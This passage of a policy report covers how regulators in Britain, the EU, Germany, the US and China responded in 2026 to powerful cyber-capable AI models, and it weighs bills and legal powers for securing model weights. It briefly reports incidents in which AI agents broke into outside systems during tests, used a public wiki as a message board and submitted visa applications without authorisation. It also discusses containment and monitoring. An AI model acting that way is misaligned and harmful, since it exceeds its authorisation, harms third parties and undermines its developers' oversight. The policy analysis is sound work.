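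Financial regulators focused on the firms that might be attacked. In a joint statement on 15 May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates Britain's financial firms, warned that frontier models could already outperform a skilled human hacker while working faster and at lower cost. They told firms to fix flaws more quickly, using automation where appropriate, and to consider the risk from old systems that suppliers no longer support. The statement also covered flaws in open-source software and whether firms had enough insurance. It added no new requirements, but it rested on existing resilience rules, so a bank could not safely ignore it.

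The governor of the Bank of England also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, on weaknesses the model had found in the financial system's defences. Anthropic agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The board's members include authorities from Japan, India, South Korea and Singapore as well as Europe, so a briefing could inform governments that had no access to the model.

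Britain therefore sought access and information. The regulators' statement did not ask AI developers to restrict their models or guard the weights better.

### The EU's long wait for Mythos

Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the European Commission was arguing that the company had duties in Europe. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said Anthropic's commitment to the EU's code of practice obliged it to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026).

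The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access to Mythos itself, without success. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 to European governments, businesses and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier's reply that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

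Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco in late May. One person familiar with the plans said any final decision on access would probably need the US government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. The Commerce Department had not yet sent Anthropic its export order, so the need for approval presumably reflected the same informal influence the White House had used in April against expanding Project Glasswing.

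Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided by 1 June to let ENISA join Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. This was a reasonable concern because outsiders had got into Mythos Preview through a contractor on its first day. The export order of 12 June then barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5.

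ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* reported a three-month delay and noted that both Anthropic and the US government had restricted access. The American controls ended on 30 June, so they cannot directly explain the last ten weeks of the delay. ENISA still did not get Anthropic's newest model, according to Abdullahi's *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (2026).

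Before its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission also tried to make access to models depend less on individual negotiations. Its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence includes what AI Office director Lucilla Sioli called a blueprint for organising that access, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

### What the EU did with its new powers

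The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the four main powers.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to developers since 24 August |
| 92 | Demand access to a model and test it | None announced |
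| 93 | Order a developer to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Impose fines | None announced |

A developer also risks a fine if it gives false or incomplete answers or refuses access to a model. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds talks with the developer. The developer can offer its own remedies during these talks, and the Commission can make them binding.

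More than 30 developers received the AI Office's first requests for information, according to Cornelißen. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duties to manage serious risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

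The European Commission had a more specific reason to question AI developers after the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, relying on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

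The EU has used its power to demand information about dangerous models and their security. The public descriptions focus on containment, and it is unclear from them how closely the AI Office asked about theft of the weights. Limits on outgoing data help with both containment and theft prevention, but an employee could still copy the weights at a company that contains its agents well.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the accidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking tests when they attacked. The objection is strongest for a model that the developer has never offered in Europe. A thief can copy a model months before its release, but if the exemption is as broad as the lawyers say, the Act's duty to protect a model may start only when the developer puts it on the market. Regnier's statement in April suggests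 that the Commission thinks companies that signed the code have accepted wider duties, but signing is voluntary.

The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI filed a report after its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about this use for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on 5 September.

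On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This is a serious threat to a company that sells in Europe, but a recall would not affect an attacker who used the model from another continent or already had a copy of the weights. The threat would be most useful for forcing a developer to improve its security, because the company could keep a large market by complying.

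Critics in Europe want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints in October about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reported that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The Commission backs a proposal from Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The Trump administration opposes international regulation, so such a body might have little influence over the most important developers.

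### Germany's new institute

Germany's first response was to ask for information. Within days of the April announcement, its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said it was in contact with Anthropic and warned that Mythos would significantly change the threat from cyberattacks (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026). A public debate followed about whether attackers could use the model against Germany's financial system (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026).

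On 8 June Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI safety and security institute, known as DE-AISI. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said it would follow the British model and bring together top experts. The government formally announced on 31 August that the institute had been established. It began in Berlin as a "virtual" institute that draws on staff at the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, which has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany.

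That arrangement may make it harder for the institute to get models. Pralle and colleagues argue that developers may hesitate to share secrets with an institute housed inside two regulators. A company might worry, for example, that the Federal Network Agency would use what it learned to ask the Commission to act. The government has said the institute will not regulate, and Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two regulators. This would protect developers' secrets, but the regulators might not hear about a specific danger the institute had found.

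The institute's pay, budget and legal form are also unsettled. Proposals for its funding range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Until Germany can do its own tests, it depends heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share. Germany has sought information and the ability to evaluate models. Its institute will have no power to restrict a model or order a developer to secure the weights.

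### Allies that depend on American models

The June shutdown showed allied governments how quickly they could lose access to a model. The European Commission said two days later that it was studying the practical effects and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. But the US Commerce Department restored access for some American organisations four days before it did so for any foreign ones.

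Even companies that Anthropic had approved could not rely on keeping access to Mythos. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the companies given access in early June first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. American officials reportedly thought one approved partner, a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China.

In April, Goldstein predicted in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that American interests would come first and the rest of the world would struggle to prepare. The prediction was broadly right about access, although foreigners also benefited when Glasswing's members fixed software used abroad.

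Allies without access to Mythos could also have started looking for flaws with smaller models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* describes how Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, got eight much smaller models to detect a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. This does not show that the smaller models are equal to Mythos, because spotting a known flaw is easier than finding it unprompted.

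Cornelißen recommends that businesses treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate project risk and write software that can easily switch to another model. The backup could be a model on the company's own machines or a second provider, though an American one would be vulnerable to the same kind of order. A downloaded model would avoid that risk, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions could push European firms towards Chinese technology.

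### China's concern and its own controls

In May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Beijing and Washington had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said the Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in such talks. This reporting is thin evidence of what Chinese leaders thought, but they had good reason to worry about a hacking model that the NSA was using.

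China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion. They mainly regulate the content a service may produce and how its provider treats users, and they do not cover models that developers do not offer to the public in mainland China. On 29 April, China launched its annual Qinglang campaign against AI misuse, which The Next Web describes as an effort to protect consumers from fraud. Neither the measures nor the campaign prevented Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3 in July.

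### The US-China incident channel

Reuters' Laurie Chen reported on 4 September that the US and Chinese governments were preparing their first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump's return to office. The American side wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Those controls are the American restriction that matters most to Chinese developers, but leaving them out probably made agreement easier.

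After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Yet *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence".

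A channel between the US and Chinese governments could be useful after an accident like the one at Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation if they believed it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two sides need to get used to talking before they face an emergency.

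The governments have not publicly settled how the channel will work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, criticized China for not publicly stating its aims, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda.

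Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The exchange will probably be limited, because the NSA's tests for covered models are classified. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that people should always control AI.

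Both governments sought information in these talks, and the Americans also wanted help watching for attacks. The announcements did not mention weight security. Cooperation on that would be awkward because American developers regard Chinese intelligence as among those most likely to steal weights, and would not want to explain their defences to it. The two governments share an interest in keeping weights away from criminal gangs, and a theft by a gang would be a sensible reason to use the channel.

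## September to December 2026: the White House accord, outside audits and bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, a few days after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, the companies promised to check their own models and let outsiders check them too. In early December they agreed on dates for these checks, and members of Congress published the strictest federal AI bills so far. During the same months, Google and Anthropic held back models of their own. Most of this activity concerned how models behave and who may use them, with little on protecting the weights from theft.

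### The four commitments

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
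2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved, including the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking followed the summer's accidents, of which Anthropic alone had reported four by the time it signed.

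Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirements, so agencies cannot fine a company for breaking it, nor can courts order one to hire an auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the accord "nonbinding".

A company that ignored the accord would still risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure. The second risk was serious because the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a company's best products offline in an evening. But this pressure depended on officials' priorities, and they could lose interest in the accord or overlook a breach by a company they liked.

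Outsiders also cannot easily shame a company for breaking a promise if they cannot tell that it has. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But under the accord's fourth layer, the auditors report to the company's own directors, so the public would have to take the directors' word for the results unless the company published them.

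News coverage of OpenAI published the same day shows why the board's role matters. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team like the one in the second layer does little good if executives can ignore it. Reporting to independent directors gives the team another way to raise its warnings.

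Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord a start, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

The accord is weaker on model weights than the voluntary commitments of 2023, because none of its four layers includes a promise to guard weights against theft. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord, although both probably hold copies of Anthropic's weights.

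### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee this work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. The force adopted its charter on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

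Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.

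The reporting system could fill the gap that the August review framework left on incidents before release. It might also cover thefts of weights, since a theft is a breach. But the force has not announced any penalty for failing to report, and a company can report only the thefts it notices.

At its October meeting, the force asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules.

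Clayton may also let the leading AI companies establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this arrangement well from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises an industry body that polices American stockbrokers. That body can fine or expel its members, with the backing of federal law. An AI body without similar legal backing could set a common standard for guarding weights, but could do little to a company that left.

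### What the auditors have to check

On 3 December the six companies and the task force agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement, which names Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene the board committee that reviews compliance.

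The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they must have standards to be audited against, and they have no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor hired early could help a company write better standards, but would then be auditing against standards it had helped write.

The published commitments do not require the auditors to examine weight security, and they name no outside standard for any part of the audit. The standards due in January are internal, so each company can largely decide what its auditor measures it against. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, but the state's Attorney General can enforce what a company has published.

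An auditor checking that models cannot break out of tests would also examine some of the defences that protect the weights, such as limits on outgoing data. But the auditor might not learn how many employees can copy the weights, or whether an old checkpoint is stored on a poorly protected server.

A company that wanted a proper audit of its weight security could start from RAND's security levels or the draft SL5 standard, though neither is a finished checklist. The easiest choice for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be the "Security Goal" that the EU's code of practice already requires them to write. An auditor could test whether a company's defences meet that goal, which would also help the company fulfil a duty that European officials can enforce.

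Much also depends on whom the companies hire. An evaluator that specialises in testing models may know little about vetting staff or shielding a building, so a company may need a second firm for weight security, though the accord does not require it to hire one.

### Google and Anthropic hold back their models

The day after its chief executive signed the accord, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) presents this as Google's decision. Officials may still have influenced who could use the model, because the review scheme Trump ordered in June lets them help choose trusted partners. No known statement from Google or the White House shows that officials did so here.

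Anthropic went further in November by postponing the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. The delay gave researchers six more weeks, until about 11 January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei was prepared to extend it.

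Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The company worried that outsiders might misuse the model and that the model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Restricting internal use makes sense after the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI. Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), published in October by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly argues that safeguards must address risky internal uses of models as well as public releases.

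Amodei described the delay as Anthropic's own choice and hoped it would prompt other developers to call for a wider halt. There is no sign that officials ordered it. It is harder to judge how much the government's earlier behaviour influenced Google and Anthropic. After June, any developer knew that releasing a dangerous model too early could lead to a sudden export order, and a company that waits voluntarily at least controls the timing.

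Both decisions limited who could use a model, but the weights could still be stolen. A delay protects the public only if the weights stay secure throughout the delay.

Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This lets outsiders test a model far more thoroughly than a brief review before launch would allow, but it also gives more people a way into the company's systems. The risk is probably worth taking if the evaluators can use the models but not copy the weights, and the company vets them as carefully as its own staff.

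### Four bills in Congress

No federal law yet requires a developer to do any of this. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of these to advance. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before sale.

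Four other bills give a good idea of the choices before Congress. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated in October.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main duty on developers | Power to stop a model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced 23 July |
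| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Publish safety information, report incidents, undergo outside audits | Emergency orders against training or release | Introduced July; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Refuse approval | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Meet government standards and admit government evaluators | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft, 2 December |
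| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Undergo periodic checks by registered evaluators | Ask a judge to block a model that poses an imminent, extreme risk | Anthropic promised to revise it |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act soon after the attack on Hugging Face. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Homeland Security Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown. Consultation could take time, and the attack was over in about four days. The duty to be able to shut a system down might help more than the order, since the company would not have to wait for the government.

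The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Under the July version, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, explains that a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The largest developers would have further duties. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation in total.

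Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider this close to what the Trump administration already does informally. Companies would probably be better off under the bill because they could cite a law when they disagreed with officials, although courts might have to decide whether the Constitution allows such licensing. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. His bill relies on private verification organisations, as the FRONTIER Act does.

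The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, could use them. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which might let a victim like Hugging Face claim compensation. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three December proposals, and the first to deal directly with AI systems that help build their successors.

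The Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act would not apply until 18 months after signing, which would be December 2028 if Trump signed it in June 2027. Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI is small and would need many more skilled testers to put a team inside every leading developer.

The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July text for doing little to establish the office that would carry out the law. That office would have to license auditors, review every incident report, revise the thresholds, collect fees from developers and advise on emergency orders. If Congress gave it these jobs without enough staff, developers might wait months for decisions, or the office might approve auditors it had barely examined.

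### What the bills would do about stolen weights

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a critical safety incident to include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. A developer would have to tell the government about a theft even if nobody had been hurt, which SB 53 does not require. It would also have to report an intruder who reached the weights but failed to copy them, which would show officials where defences were weak.

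The bill would require reporting a theft but not preventing one. It would not have covered the Discord group's access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, because the group apparently never reached the weights. The bill's compute threshold would also exclude most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, unless the new office used its power to change the threshold.

A kill switch would work only on copies that the developer controls. If a foreign intelligence agency had stolen a model's weights, an order to shut the model down would leave the agency's copy running while cutting off the company's customers, including people trying to defend themselves against that copy. The effectiveness of a kill switch law therefore depends heavily on weight security, and Congress would do well to require both.

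Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set mandatory safety standards for developers. Officials might be able to include weight protection in those standards, and evaluators already working inside a company would be well placed to check it. A licensing system could also make adequate security a condition of approval, but approval comes at the end of development, and a thief can steal a checkpoint long before then.

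In July, Schiff and three colleagues from both parties proposed a smaller bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let developers share information about security threats, including distillation by foreign companies, which is another way of taking a model's abilities. Rival companies may currently hesitate to share this information for fear of breaking competition law. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour. It would help companies that already want to defend themselves, and would cost the government very little.

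### Anthropic's two proposals

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

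Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a judge to block the model, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*.

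A hearing before a judge would have given Anthropic much better protection than it had in June, but the legal standard is hard to meet. Officials could hardly have shown that the jailbreak Amazon found would soon cause $1 billion in damage. They might also have struggled to block Mythos Preview in April, because the British tests did not establish how well it could attack well-defended networks. If officials must wait until a danger is clearly imminent, they may be too late to stop it.

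Poor weight security would not meet the test either, unless the department could show that a theft was about to lead to one of the three listed harms.

Many safety advocates were angry about the draft. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent legally. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected proposals it had promoted openly since June, but soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

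About six weeks later, in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed much stricter measures: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has promised only to experiment with a two-week wait.

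According to Johnson, Amodei sees two ways to slow development. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training and deploying new models until they have matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggested that CAISI, under its new name, could decide when a pause was necessary.

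Amodei's second option could also keep a rule on weights from starting too late. If the safeguards included protection against theft, a developer would have to secure its data centres before training a more dangerous model in them, which would be much more useful than a duty that began at release. SL5 takes years to build, so such a law would probably have to start with SL3 and raise the requirement later.

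### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. He had raised a similar objection to a lower compute threshold. Anthropic can afford lawyers, auditors and secure buildings that a start-up with 20 employees cannot.

That worry is reasonable for any rule with high fixed costs, and lawmakers have tried to address it by exempting small companies. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act* said that covering only developers with large research budgets would leave smaller innovators free to build. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill focused on only a "handful" of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national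 rules for advanced AI* (2026). A start-up that has not spent $1 billion would be exempt from the annual audit.

Other critics think Anthropic wants rules that are too weak. Hashim thought the October draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Neely, a governance consultant, gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warned that companies tend to propose standards they can meet. This criticism fits the October draft quite well, since the draft let developers pay their evaluators and made it very difficult to block a release. It is hard to criticize the November plan this way, because it would let the government stop a company's training, giving it far more power over Anthropic than it has now.

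Anthropic would probably benefit commercially from some of its proposals. But its motives matter less than what the rule contains, which Congress can judge without trusting Amodei. Congress could exempt small developers, have the government choose the evaluators, and fund them through a fee on developers. Government testing, as in the SAFE AI Act, would also remove the most obvious conflict of interest, that an evaluator may want the developer to hire it again.

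The White House accord is easier to criticize as regulatory capture than most of the bills, because it lets six large companies set their own standards and choose their own auditors, and they may soon run their own regulatory body. Sacks, who objected to Amodei's plan, praised the accord.

Democrats won a House majority in the November 2026 midterm elections, which improved the prospects for a law. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. The December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some of them. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision, but the two are still talking.

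Of the three December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so they have time to add a clear duty to protect weights.

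## Legal powers that could compel weight security

No federal law in force in December 2026 requires an American developer to guard an unreleased model's weights to a set standard. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility and not as a private business decision. Unless Congress passes a new law, a President who agreed would have to rely on existing laws written for other purposes. Officials could use some of these to make a company reveal how it guards its weights, or to deny it government business if it guards them badly. None clearly lets officials order a company to protect every copy of the weights to a given security level, such as SL3 on RAND's scale.

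### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act gives its powers to the President, who usually delegates them to departments such as Commerce. He can use them when he judges an order necessary for national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to accept government orders for national defence that they are able to fill, and to put those orders ahead of other work, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The Act also allows loans, incentives and voluntary agreements with industry, and lets officials demand information and inspect premises.

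The Defense Production Act's power to demand information is the easiest to apply to weights. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes how the Biden administration used this power to make developers report their safety tests. Officials could use it again to find out how many employees can copy a model's weights, but it would not let them order developers to improve their security.

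To do that, the government would have to place an order. It could buy the use of a model and require the company to host it at SL3, but that condition would most naturally cover only the copy that served the government. To cover the other copies, officials might cite the President's power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and argue that data centres are facilities whose use he can make conditional on good security. That would be a new use of a law about supply, and a court might well reject it.

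On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic supplied its models on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that the legal answer depended on what the government was demanding. An order for the existing model on different contract terms is fairly close to an ordinary purchase, while an order to retrain the model is closer to a demand for a new product. An order to secure the model's weights falls somewhere between them, because the model stays the same but the company has to rebuild the systems that store it.

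Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years, so using them aggressively is politically risky. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries.

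The Act might be more useful for a developer that wants better security. Officials could give priority to its orders for encryption devices, help pay for equipment, and let rival developers agree on common security measures with some protection from competition law.

### Emergency economic powers

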